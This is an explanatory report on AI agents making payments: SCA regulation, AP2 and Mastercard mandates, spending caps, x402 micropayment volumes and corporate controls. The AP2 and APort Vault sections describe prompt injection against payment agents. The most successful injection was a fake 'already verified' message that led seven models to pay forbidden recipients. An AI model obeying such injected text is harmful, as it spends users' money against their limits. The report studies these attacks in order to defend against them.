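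The FCA has been more cautious about new law. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the priority was to make full use of existing powers. On 19 October, the FCA's Jessica Rusu said it would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a trusted framework for "agentic finance", covering agents' identity, the authority customers delegate to them, accountability and execution. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that guidance the FCA published the same day describes good practice but creates no new regulatory expectations.

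The most direct statement on payments is in the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, which says firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, they should also consider whether it is appropriate to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liability they would take on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. The FCA has neither approved nor banned payments by agents, leaving banks to make the initial decision on whether to accept them.

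The EU has reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept SCA and left much of the detail, including exemptions, to technical standards that the EBA would draft. It also proposed giving customers the same refund right for merchant-initiated payments that they have for direct debits. How the EU treats agents will depend heavily on those standards. Until new ones apply, providers have to apply rules from 2018 to agents.

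### What an agent can do today

The safest route is for the agent to prepare the payment and the customer to authenticate it. GoCardless tested this with Trussell, a charity that supports food banks. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes how an agent helps a donor set up a Direct Debit in a chat window, where the donor confirms it in a checkout. GoCardless says this produced the UK's first live agent-led payment between bank accounts, in September 2026. As with any Direct Debit, the donor approves only the mandate, not each payment collected under it.

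An agent can also rely on a trusted payee list. If a customer puts her supermarket on the list, her bank can let later payments to it through without SCA, and the exemption itself sets no limit on the amount. The list works as an allowlist that the bank enforces. It suits an agent that restocks the kitchen from one shop, but not one that searches the web for the cheapest seller, because the customer would have to authenticate the payment to each new seller.

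The exemptions for small payments and for risk analysis allow a wider choice of sellers, though they depend on the bank or the shop's payment provider. Under the low-value exemption, the customer must still authenticate from time to time. Risk analysis permits larger purchases, but an agent may have trouble passing it because its purchases could come at odd hours, from a data centre and in quick succession, which automatic checks flag as suspicious.

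Merchant-initiated payments may become the broadest way for agents to spend without human approval. Suppose a shopping platform gets a customer to authenticate one mandate and then charges her card for whatever her agent orders. If the platform counts as the initiator, strong customer authentication (SCA) applies only once, when she sets up the mandate. But if the law treats the agent as acting for the customer, then arguably she initiates each payment through it, and SCA applies every time. Whether a purchase needs human authentication could therefore depend on how the platform describes it.

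Solicitors Journal suggests another possibility, in which the customer authenticates once and the agent then uses a digital token representing that authentication. This would be lawful only if the arrangement satisfied SCA in substance as well as form. A token that lets the agent choose the payee and amount later would be hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, because the customer would have authenticated without knowing either.

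In UK open banking, variable recurring payments let a customer authorise a series of payments of different amounts from a bank account. Firms began offering new kinds of variable recurring payments in 2026 under a commercial scheme, and the Treasury plans to give payment firms a legal right to use them. One option would require a bank to let a payment firm lodge a mandate for a series of payments if the firm asked. This would give agents a legal route designed for standing permission, so they would not have to rely on an exemption meant for something else.

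Payments in stablecoins can avoid SCA entirely. The Treasury notes that the UK does not yet regulate the use of stablecoins in payments, though it intends to bring some under payment law.

### Erosion or a better-targeted rule

The contactless limit is a poor fit for the erosion argument, in which firms push to loosen a limit and other people bear the losses. The FCA pushed for the change, most banks did not want it, and banks must still by law refund customers for unauthorised fraud. The legal cap was repealed outright, but the £100 limit so far remains as a commercial choice.

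The online exemptions are also better targeted than a flat cap in one respect, because under transaction risk analysis a provider earns higher ceilings by keeping fraud low and loses them if fraud rises. A rule for agents could similarly let those with good records make larger payments without human approval. The EBA and ECB describe the exemptions as a balance between security and convenience, and note that providers that use them take on liability for unauthorised payments.

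That liability does not protect customers completely. Customers in the EEA bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, with shares in individual countries ranging from 12% to over 87%. Where customers bear most of the losses, a provider is much less likely to consider the harm that skipping SCA can cause.

The stronger signs that SCA is eroding are in the payments it does not cover. Merchants benefit from charging stored cards without an authentication check, and these payments have above-average fraud. Providers also treat a large share of online payments as outside SCA, and this share is poorly explained. If platforms can classify an agent's purchases as merchant-initiated, SCA could remain in force but apply to few of them.

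So far, the UK and EU seem to be targeting strong customer authentication (SCA) at particular payments more than eroding it. The UK has removed the fixed contactless cap, and many other payments are exempt, but SCA still covers most card spending in the EEA and seems to reduce fraud. The UK reforms will be a harder test, because the FCA will be writing new authentication rules while the government tries to attract the firms that would benefit from fewer checks.

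## Spending mandates, caps and allowlists for shopping agents

Payment firms are building systems that record what a shopper has decided in advance her agent may buy, and check each purchase against that record. Google launched one, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. More than 60 firms backed it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 is an open standard that any agent developer, shop or payment firm can use. It adds signed records to payments made by card or other means, but does not move money itself.

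### How AP2 handles a purchase

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* uses "mandate" for two kinds of signed record. A closed mandate authorises one finished basket at one price. If the user signs it herself, she has given human approval for that purchase. An open mandate gives the agent authority to act within set limits after she has left.

Both kinds of mandate come in pairs. The checkout mandate goes to the shop and covers the goods, while the payment mandate goes to the payment firms and covers the amount, the payee and the card. The buyer's budget is in the payment mandate, so the shop doesn't have to learn how much she was willing to spend.

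Suppose a woman asks her agent for a pair of running shoes and stays to approve the purchase.

1. The agent finds a pair and asks the shop for a final basket. The shop signs the basket, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent chooses one of her cards and drafts the two closed mandates.
3. A screen called the trusted surface shows her the details. No AI model may run this screen, so the agent cannot misdescribe the purchase there.
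4. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
5. Her wallet provider, which supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token for that purchase.
6. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.

The bank that issued the card can still refuse the payment or ask for proof of identity, and it may receive a signal that an agent took part.

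### What changes when the user is absent

Now suppose she wants the shoes only if the price falls below $100, and does not want to wait around for that to happen. The agent must tell her how it has interpreted her request. She confirms this on the trusted surface and signs open mandates that list the acceptable shoes, the shops and the highest price. The mandates also contain the agent's cryptographic key, so only that agent can use them.

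When the price falls, the agent obtains a signed basket and signs the closed mandates itself. It then sends both versions of the mandates to the firms involved, which compare the purchase with the limits she signed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires firms to make these comparisons with ordinary program code, even if they use an AI model to communicate with the agent.

| Who checks | What they check |
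|---|---|
| Shop | The items and the seller are among those she allowed |
| Wallet provider and, in some cases, the card network | The amount, payee, card and date are within her limits |
| The shop's payment processor | The payment token belongs to this basket |

The shop can also require her to confirm the purchase, for instance if she asked for "running shoes" rather than a particular product and the shop doubts that it can meet her request. If a shop or wallet provider cannot verify one of her limits, it can return an error, and the purchase then goes to her for approval.

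AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. They accept that an injected instruction could make the agent choose a poor or malicious product, and rely on the limits to bound the loss. For example, a misled agent could waste $99 on bad shoes but could not spend $500.

The protection against repeat purchases is weaker. A misled agent might use one open mandate to buy several pairs. AP2 makes the agent's developer responsible for preventing this with code that the model does not control. Wallet providers, networks and payment processors may refuse the duplicates, but AP2 does not require them to. If the developer's code fails and none of these firms blocks the extra purchases, she could be charged several times the $100 she authorized.

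### Which limits exist and who chooses them

AP2's Payment Mandate can limit the amount of each payment, the total budget, the number and frequency of payments, and their dates. A user can also restrict the agent to certain payees and cards. The Checkout Mandate adds lists of permitted shops and items.

Developers can add other limits, but a firm that receives a limit it does not recognise must treat the purchase as failing it. Suppose a traveller tells her agent to book only hotels with free cancellation. A hotel whose software has no rule for this would have to reject the booking or ask her to approve it. Developers who want agents to complete purchases therefore have a reason to leave out unusual limits, even when users would want them.

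AP2 makes the limits optional and sets no default amount. It recommends that a mandate last only as long as the task requires, and in one of its examples the permission lasts an hour. It also advises developers to notify users of purchases and let them manage their active mandates.

The agent drafts the mandate and the user approves it, so the agent's developer strongly influences the first figure the user sees. If the developer earns a commission on sales, it benefits from a higher figure. AP2 also allows the developer to run the approval screen and sign the mandate with its own key, in which case a shop has to rely on the developer's claim that the user agreed.

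Mastercard developed a similar system with Google. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record that links the cardholder's identity and instructions to the agent's purchase. Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for payments by agents. Users can limit amounts, items and sellers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, which reproduces the project's own description, software can enforce the numerical limits, but descriptive fields only provide context. Software could therefore enforce a hotel limit of $300 a night but not a request for "somewhere quiet".

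The permissions can also last much longer than an hour. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party summary, gives their lifetime as about 15 minutes when the user is present and 24 hours to 30 days when the agent acts alone. A user who is present approves the basket. PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* explains that when the agent acts alone, the shop assesses whether it needs further confirmation.

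If a shop asks the shopper to confirm a purchase, it may lose the sale when she doesn't answer, but if it doesn't ask, it may have to refund her when the agent buys the wrong thing. AP2 and Verifiable Intent supply evidence of what she authorised for use in disputes. AP2 lets the payment networks decide who pays for disputed purchases, and their decisions will affect how often shops ask.

In *AESP*, Wang (2026) proposes a stricter design for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Every payment goes through eight checks, one of which flags the first payment to a new payee. If a payment fails any check, the user has to approve it on her own device. Raising a spending limit requires biometric confirmation, such as a fingerprint.

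| System | Who sets the limits | What brings the user back |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The agent drafts them and the user signs | A shop or wallet provider cannot verify a limit, the shop doubts it can meet the request, or a firm demands proof of identity |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | The user signs them | The shop wants further confirmation |
| Wang's AESP | The user sets them | A payment fails a check, or the user wants to raise a limit |

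### A $3,000 holiday

A cap leaves many decisions to the agent. Suppose a woman wants a week in Lisbon for two and signs a mandate with a total budget of $3,000, a cap of $1,500 per payment and an allowlist of four sellers. AP2 could express all three limits because it has settings for a payment mandate that an agent can reuse on demand within a budget.

She has left the agent to choose the travel dates, flight times, hotel and its neighbourhood. It also chooses between refundable and non-refundable fares, whether to pay now or later, and the order of the purchases, which matters because the flights fix the dates for everything else. Overnight, the agent makes four purchases.

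| Purchase | Paid now | Due later | Refund if she cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,240 | $0 | None |
| Hotel | $500 deposit | $1,500 | None |
| Car hire | $340 | $0 | Full |
| Boat tour | $160 | $0 | None |
| **Total** | **$2,240** | **$1,500** | **$340** |

Every payment is within the cap and goes to an approved seller, and $760 of the budget remains. But she has also agreed to pay the hotel $1,500 later, which the budget doesn't count, so the holiday will cost $3,740. If she cancels everything, she loses $1,900. Paying the hotel costs less and she gets a holiday, so she will probably go and spend $740 more than she intended.

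None of the purchases is absurd by itself. After the flights, and allowing for the car and the tour, she had $1,260 left for a hotel. If the booking had required her approval, she would have seen the hotel's full price while she could still choose another.

She needed a limit on the total price of each booking, including later payments. A lower cap per payment would not have solved the problem, because a $600 cap would have blocked the flights she wanted and still allowed the hotel deposit. Alternatively, the agent could have shown her the whole plan before buying anything. That would have taken one approval instead of four and let her catch the mistake when it cost nothing to fix.

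How a system counts spending can also change how much a budget allows. At Dakota, a payment firm, each approved payee has its own budget unless the mandate sets an overall ceiling, so a $3,000 limit with four sellers would permit $12,000 in total. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling before a customer can add a payee to an existing mandate.

AP2 cannot yet split one list of permitted items across several checkouts, because its designers have not settled how to prevent duplicate orders. A traveller who wants to specify which items an agent may buy from four sellers would have to sign four checkout mandates. If each came with its own payment mandate, she would have to divide the budget among them herself.

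### Limits inside and outside the model

The holiday went over budget even though the agent obeyed every limit. Someone could also persuade an agent to ignore a limit. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), a benchmark published in September, compares agents that must follow a spending policy by themselves with agents whose payments also go through an outside check.

The attacks came from a public contest that began in March 2026, with a prize pool of $6,500. Contestants chatted with a payment agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it send money where it should not. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks and replayed them against 14 AI models from eight developers. In half the set-ups, any transfer the model requested went through. In the other half, a separate program first checked each transfer against the policy and blocked any that broke a rule. The models received the same instructions in both.

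The middle three of the contest's five levels offer the most useful comparison. In those levels, the policy allowed payments only to one or three named recipients and capped the amount.

| Middle three levels | Model alone | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Replays with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Replays with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

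The outside check denied 187 of the 25,640 requested transfers it evaluated, so it did not get its zero by blocking everything. It denied 148 for a forbidden recipient, 17 for an invalid amount, 13 for exceeding a limit and 9 for lacking a required code.

The models also did fairly well without the outside check, paying a forbidden recipient in about one replay in 550. Five of the 14 never did so. But this average is a poor guide to the risk, because an attacker can reuse a trick that works. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and 67 came from a single session. In the most successful trick, the attacker typed a fake message suggesting that the bank's software had already verified the recipient. It worked on seven models. It had no effect on the outside check, which examined only the recipient and not the conversation.

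The zero is not very surprising, because a program that correctly compares each recipient with a list will always block recipients who are not on it. The result shows that attackers could not use persuasion to make this program break its rule, but money could still get out through a badly written policy or a route around the program. Even if the 790 sessions are treated as a sample, they cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 0.38%.

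Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the check, and also designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. The outcome is recorded fact rather than opinion, and Uchibeke released most of the data, but nobody independent took part in the study and a planned human review of a sample was not finished. At one of the three levels, the program was stricter than the published version of the policy. Every conversation was an attack, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often such a check would block purchases that customers want.

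For shoppers, the 25,370 replays that ended in a payment matter more than the 187 denials. In each of those payment replays, someone tried to manipulate the agent, and the check allowed the payment because the recipient and amount were permitted. Uchibeke does not judge whether these payments were legitimate. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call the general problem "misuse under valid authorization" in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains. An outside check does not protect shoppers from a dishonest seller who is already on the allowlist.

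The check is also only as strict as the mandate. At the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and payments of up to $50,000, the same program approved 1,912 of 1,928 transfers. If users widen their mandates, the check will protect them less, even if it still works perfectly.

### A resting point or a step towards higher caps

Mandates could be a stable compromise. They remove the long waits that make human approval expensive, and they take very little time to enforce. Uchibeke cites an earlier measurement of 53 milliseconds for the outside check. Firms therefore gain almost nothing by removing the check, so they are more likely to push for changes to the spending caps and allowlists.

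Gong's argument for bounded autonomy suggests that the commercial pressure to let agents spend without human approval may be weak for everyday shopping. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases a year, five of which cost more than $50, and must ask its user before exceeding a cap. With a $50 cap, answering its questions would take her two and a half minutes a year, at 30 seconds each. A $500 cap might save her that time, but it would raise the most she could lose on a single purchase from $50 to $500.

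The exceptions are purchases that cannot wait for the user's approval. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent buying tickets the moment they go on sale. The user must authorize the full price in advance, because the tickets may sell out before she can respond.

On the other reading, mandates are a stage on the way to wider authority. The history of AP2 supports part of this. According to the AP2 roadmap, the first version concentrated on purchases made with the user present. Seven months after the launch, Google released version 0.2, which added full support for purchases made while the user is absent. On the same day, it gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, which will develop it alongside Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.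 The Verifiable Intent project describes its support for both kinds of purchase as "allowing gradual migration". The industry is clearly moving from approvals to mandates, but this does not show that caps will keep rising once mandates are in place.

Caps could drift upwards because users notice a cap that is too low much more readily than one that is too high. Suppose a cap of $50 blocks a $180 coat. While the user still wants the coat, the app offers to raise her limit to $200. If she accepts, a misled agent can spend up to $200 at a time from then on, and the app never suggests lowering the limit again. After a few years, her cap will reflect her largest purchase rather than her usual ones.

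The app could instead offer a one-time approval for the coat and leave the cap at $50. AP2 supports this, because a purchase that falls outside the limits can go back to the user for ordinary approval. The developer chooses which button the app shows first, and that choice may affect the size of caps more than anything in the protocol.

With a signed mandate, a firm cannot raise the spending limit simply by giving notice, because the altered mandate would no longer match the signature. Ordinary consumer contracts often lack this safeguard. But in the version of AP2 where the developer holds the signing key, it depends on the developer's honesty. Wang's requirement of a fingerprint to raise a limit adds some protection, although a shopper in a hurry will readily provide one.

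To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know what limits people choose, how many keep the suggested figure, and how often they raise a limit after a refusal. Specifications such as AP2 list the possible limits but don't show which ones people use. Agent developers and wallet providers are best placed to collect this data. Wang writes that no earlier work had measured the delay, false alarms and inconvenience caused by human control over agents' payments.

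The incentives favour some upward drift in spending limits, at least where developers earn more from completed sales and other people bear part of the losses. Drift is less likely where the app makes approving a single purchase as easy as raising the limit, or where the developer has to pay for bad purchases.

Shopping agents can now buy without human approval, and this has so far required no change in the law. Approval was mostly a feature of checkout pages designed for people, and Google, Mastercard and their partners have made it optional. The spending caps that replace it are still in place, but users and developers can agree to loosen them. Unless the law sets a maximum, a mandate to spend $50,000 with any seller is as valid as one to buy a single pair of shoes.

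## Payments of a few cents between machines

AI agents often need to buy small things from other software, such as a page of scraped text, a share price or a few seconds of computing. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives the example of Firecrawl, which charges one cent per query for web scraping. An agent may make hundreds of such purchases during one task, so having a person approve each one is much harder to justify than it is for shoes or a holiday.

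### The cost of asking about one cent

At $24 an hour, ten seconds of a person's time costs about 7 cents. Checking a one-cent payment can save at most one cent, so approval loses money no matter how often the agent makes mistakes. At the error rates in the earlier shopping example, a ten-second check saves more than it costs only on payments above about $8.

Card fees cause a similar problem. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents at Stripe, a payment processor.

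| Payment | Ten seconds of a person's time | Card fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 7 cents | 30 cents |
| 5 cents | 7 cents | 30 cents |
| 50 cents | 7 cents | 31 cents |
| $20 | 7 cents | 88 cents |

Stripe's minimum for payments by agents is 50 cents by card and one cent in stablecoins, according to its *Machine payments*.

A prepaid balance avoids most of both costs. Approving one $20 top-up costs a person less than a dollar in time and fees, and the agent can then make 2,000 one-cent purchases. Many sellers already offer prepaid balances or subscriptions. Levine notes that Firecrawl and similar companies accept cards, and that paying per query lets an agent try a service once without an account.

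Visa says earlier attempts at tiny online payments failed because of fixed card fees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on both technologies, instead blames the mental effort of deciding whether each item is worth a few cents. It adds that such payments still did not catch on after cryptocurrencies had lowered the fees. That history favours the survey's explanation, although early cryptocurrencies were also awkward to use. If the survey is right, a market in tiny payments can exist only if people stop approving them one by one.

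### How x402 works

The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a reply that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s and that websites hardly ever used. An agent buying a one-cent price report would go through six steps.

1. **Request.** The agent asks the seller's server for the report, as a browser asks for a web page.
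2. **Price.** The server replies "402 Payment Required" and gives the price, the currency and the address to pay.
3. **Signature.** The agent's wallet, the software that holds its cryptographic key, signs an authorisation to transfer exactly one cent to that address. The currency is usually USDC, a stablecoin tied to the US dollar.
4. **Retry.** The agent repeats its request and attaches the signed authorisation.
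5. **Settlement.** The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The facilitator pays the network's fee.
6. **Delivery.** Once the blockchain confirms the transfer, the server sends the report with a receipt.

Cloudflare explains that the facilitator never holds the money. It cannot redirect the payment either, because the signature covers the payee and the amount. In an example from the blockchain network Avalanche, the authorisation expires after 65 seconds and includes a number that prevents reuse.

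Dynamic linking under strong customer authentication (SCA) also ties consent to one amount and one payee. But in x402 a program can hold the key, so the signature does not show that a person agreed. The agent also pays before it sees the report, and none of the six steps returns the money if the report is useless.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) writes, "No human approves the payment." This is normal practice, but x402 doesn't require it, and a wallet could require its owner's approval before signing. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes Base MCP, a tool launched in May 2026 that lets agents use wallets on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, but requires the owner to approve every payment. CryptoSlate estimates that if people had spent 5 to 15 seconds approving each x402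 payment in May, it would have taken them between 4,000 and 12,000 hours in total.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, launched a second protocol, MPP, in March 2026. Cloudflare's *MPP (Machine Payments Protocol)* describes the same sequence of request, 402 reply and payment, but sellers can accept cards as well as stablecoins. MPP also has sessions, in which an agent sets money aside once and draws on it for many purchases. An agent might set aside $1, make 400 calls at a fifth of a cent each, and get 20 cents back. The blockchain records only the session's opening and final settlement, so the network fee does not grow with each call.

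### Where a person can keep control

A wallet's owner can still decide how much money to put in, how fast the agent may spend it and whom it may pay. MPP's *Managing agent spend* gives an example of a key that lets an agent spend up to $10 a day for seven days, all to a single recipient. The owner can revoke the key sooner. One approval covers up to 7,000 one-cent payments. If the owner spent five minutes deciding whether to approve the key, her time would cost $2, about 3% of the $70 the agent could spend.

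The daily limit also limits losses that a check on each payment would miss. An agent stuck in a loop might make ten one-cent payments a second, which would cost $360 an hour. Each request would look harmless on its own. A $10 daily limit would stop the payments after 100 seconds.

Other limits are weaker than they look. In the same guide, the agent's payment software rejects any charge above one cent and any session deposit above $1. According to MPP, the one-cent limit does not cap total spending, and the $1 limit applies to each payment channel separately.

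Limiting the money in an agent's wallet is the simplest control, because an agent with $20 can lose only $20. Automatic refills remove much of this protection. If a program tops up the wallet from the company's account whenever the balance falls below $5, the agent can eventually spend everything in that account unless another limit stops it.

In Gong's example of how these controls could work together, an agent that needs market prices checks that the seller is on an allowlist and that the fee is below its cap, then pays and attaches the receipt to a risk report. Staff can review the report later, so their review doesn't delay the purchase. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards must work when no person is continuously present, since slow manual checks would cancel the benefit of instant payment.

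Whoever reviews these payments needs to look at totals and rates. Hodge points out that the payments fall below nearly every alert threshold for value but exceed nearly every threshold for transaction count. A compliance system built for human customers could therefore miss a serious loss while flagging harmless activity.

### How much of the activity is independent demand

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that most of the x402 activity they studied was not evidence of independent customers. The number of payments, taken alone, suggests a large market. *A402* (2026), which proposes a more secure alternative to x402, cites more than 100 million payments in seven months as "rapid adoption".

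One study examined x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Base does not label these payments, so the study counted USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. It found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed a signed authorisation would have given a total of $42 billion.

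Ling and colleagues next had to distinguish purchases from money that operators moved among their own wallets. The usual signs of fake trading are identical amounts and activity at all hours, but a genuine agent buying data at a fixed price shows the same pattern. The researchers instead traced who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money afterwards, then sorted the payments into three classes.

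| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | The payer and payee belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The payee is outside the payer's group, or the payer belongs to no known group | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

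Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds. The 337 wallets in the largest internal group made 31.6 million payments to one address. That address sent 98% of the money back to the wallet's original funder.

Such activity is cheap because the facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. It can also raise a service's position in public rankings, which list services by number of payments. When the largest facilitator began charging on 1 January 2026, the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Some large groups of wallets shut down in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain the whole fall.

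The number of paying wallets also fell from 175,000 in October to 47,000 in December, while total payments grew and payments per wallet rose from 23 to 920. A growing market would normally attract more buyers.

### Why the bounds lie so far apart

Ling and colleagues put independent demand between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. The upper bound includes all internal and unattributed payments, since they could not prove these fictitious. The lower bound includes only unattributed payments to sellers listed in Coinbase's public catalogue.

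The gap consists of the $7.4 million in internal payments and $12.6 million that went to recipients outside the catalogue. A company that holds wallets for many real customers may fund them all from one account, which looks much like an operator funding its own wallets. The recipients outside the catalogue might be private data services or ordinary wallets that sell nothing.

A blockchain records the transfer but not whether the seller delivered anything, so more blockchain data would not settle either question. Sellers' delivery records could narrow the range.

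The lower bound is not certain. A seller could pay itself from a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it, and a person's simple script leaves the same record as an AI agent. The internal share also depends on how the researchers grouped the wallets. If they kept only the groups supported by at least two independent signs, the fictitious and internal classes together would fall from 85% of payments to 72%, which would not change the main finding.

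### What other counts add

Visa worked with Artemis, a blockchain data company, on a count that leaves out payments identified as tests or as wallets trading with themselves. Hodge and Jin and colleagues also published totals.

| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
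| Visa and Artemis | Several blockchains, May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,000 | 5 cents |

Visa describes the average payment as "a fraction of a cent", but its own totals work out to about 14 cents. Its totals for MPP, about $25,000 in 115,000 payments, work out to 22 cents. The difference affects the case against human approval, because ten seconds of a person's time costs about half as much as a 14-cent payment but more than thirteen times as much as a half-cent one.

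Most payments are smaller than these averages. A study by Chainalysis, another blockchain-analysis company, found that 87% of x402 payments on Base were for ten cents or less, according to wallstreet:online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. The most common range was one to ten cents. Having a person approve each payment would therefore be wasteful for most purchases, even though Visa's description is wrong.

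Visa's total is also hard to reconcile with CryptoSlate's figures, although both come from Artemis. CryptoSlate gives 4.85 million adjusted payments for the busiest month. Even twelve months at that rate would total only 58 million, about half of Visa's number. Visa and CryptoSlate probably excluded different payments, so neither figure is a reliable measure of genuine use.

Hodge tried to estimate how much of the money came from AI agents. He first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for wallets that made small payments of varying amounts. By his permissive test, 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million, possibly came from agents. A stricter test, which also required months of activity and either a public registration or more than one seller, lowered the share to 0.6%, or about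 $154,000. He puts the recent volume at $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

These tests may miss many real agents. An agent that buys the same weather report every hour would look like a script to Hodge, because it always pays the same price. But TRM Labs sells monitoring for such payments and gains if the market looks important, so a low estimate from it is more credible than a high one would be.

The best evidence of growth is repeat use. According to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish report on the Chainalysis study, 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, up from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. The study counted only wallets that had paid on at least two days. Chainalysis sees the refills as a sign that people are moving beyond one-off trials. However, an operator moving money between its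 own wallets would also refill them. The figures also don't show whether a person approved each refill.

In October 2026, CoinGape's *XRP Ledger Sets Milestone* reported that x402 payments on the XRP Ledger, another blockchain, had passed 10 million. At the token price in the same article, they were worth about $20,000 in total, or less than a fifth of a cent each. t54, the company that announced the milestone, also ran one of the largest internal groups in Ling and colleagues' study. The number of new payments is weak evidence of demand, though t54's involvement does not mean they are fictitious.

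### Investment ahead of demand

These figures are too small to show strong commercial pressure. Even if all of Ling and colleagues' $20.3 million were genuine, a 1% fee would have earned the industry about $200,000 in 280 days. Few companies would lobby to change the law over that amount. The case supports the claim that delegating costs less than asking for human approval, but it gives little evidence that firms lose customers by asking, because the market has so few customers.

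In early 2026, Bloomberg reported $24 million of agent payments in 30 days. Levine, a partner at the investment firm a16z crypto, found about $3 million on the blockchain, and only $1.6 million after an Artemis analyst had filtered out wallets that traded with themselves. He argues that Coinbase, Stripe, Cloudflare and Google are betting that agents will become the usual buyers, not building for $1.6 million a month. His firm would benefit if they were right.

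AWS, Google, Mastercard, Stripe and Visa have all joined the foundation that oversees x402. Their membership shows that they think the market might grow, and investment often comes before demand. But joining costs companies of that size very little, and they may have done so mainly to avoid being left out. Their membership does not show that customers are already pushing them to remove controls.

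The investment matters more for how the systems are designed. Developers are choosing the default settings now, while little money is at stake, and x402 payments are already normally made without a person's approval. If use grows later, lawmakers who want people involved will have to change systems that many businesses rely on. Expected sales can therefore create pressure to remove human approval years before those sales happen.

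The same developers have also built daily limits, expiry dates and allowlists, and tiny payments give them little reason to remove these. They have more reason to do so when an agent runs out of money at night and its work stops until morning. An automatic refill solves that problem, so refills without an overall cap would be a better sign that human control is weakening than a rising number of payments.

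As with shopping agents, no law required a person to approve each payment, and Coinbase, Stripe and their partners replaced approval with budgets. The facilitators have paid the network fees, including about $241,000 for payments by the operators that Ling and colleagues identified. Wallet owners will probably bear the losses from bad purchases at first, since Visa notes that existing law does not make clear whether the owner, the agent's developer, the platform or the seller is responsible.

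## Corporate payments and the internal controls on them

Large companies rarely let one employee spend their money alone. Several people handle each supplier's bill, and auditors test whether they do it properly. The pressure to drop human approval therefore faces stronger obstacles in corporate payments than in shopping or one-cent purchases, where approval was mostly a convention of checkout design.

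### One invoice, from order to reconciliation

Suppose a manufacturer buys 400 valves at $120 each, a total of $48,000.

1. **Purchase order.** A planner asks for the valves and her manager approves the request. A buyer then sends the supplier a purchase order, which commits the company to pay if the valves arrive.
2. **Receipt.** A warehouse worker counts the delivery and records 400 valves.
3. **Matching.** Software or a clerk compares the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice. If the invoice charges for 440 valves, the clerk holds it and asks why.
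4. **Approval.** The manager whose budget bears the cost approves the invoice. Some companies skip this step when all three documents agree.
5. **Release.** One employee enters the payment in the bank's system and a second employee releases it.
6. **Reconciliation.** Someone else compares the bank statement with the company's books and looks for payments that are missing, duplicated or unexplained.

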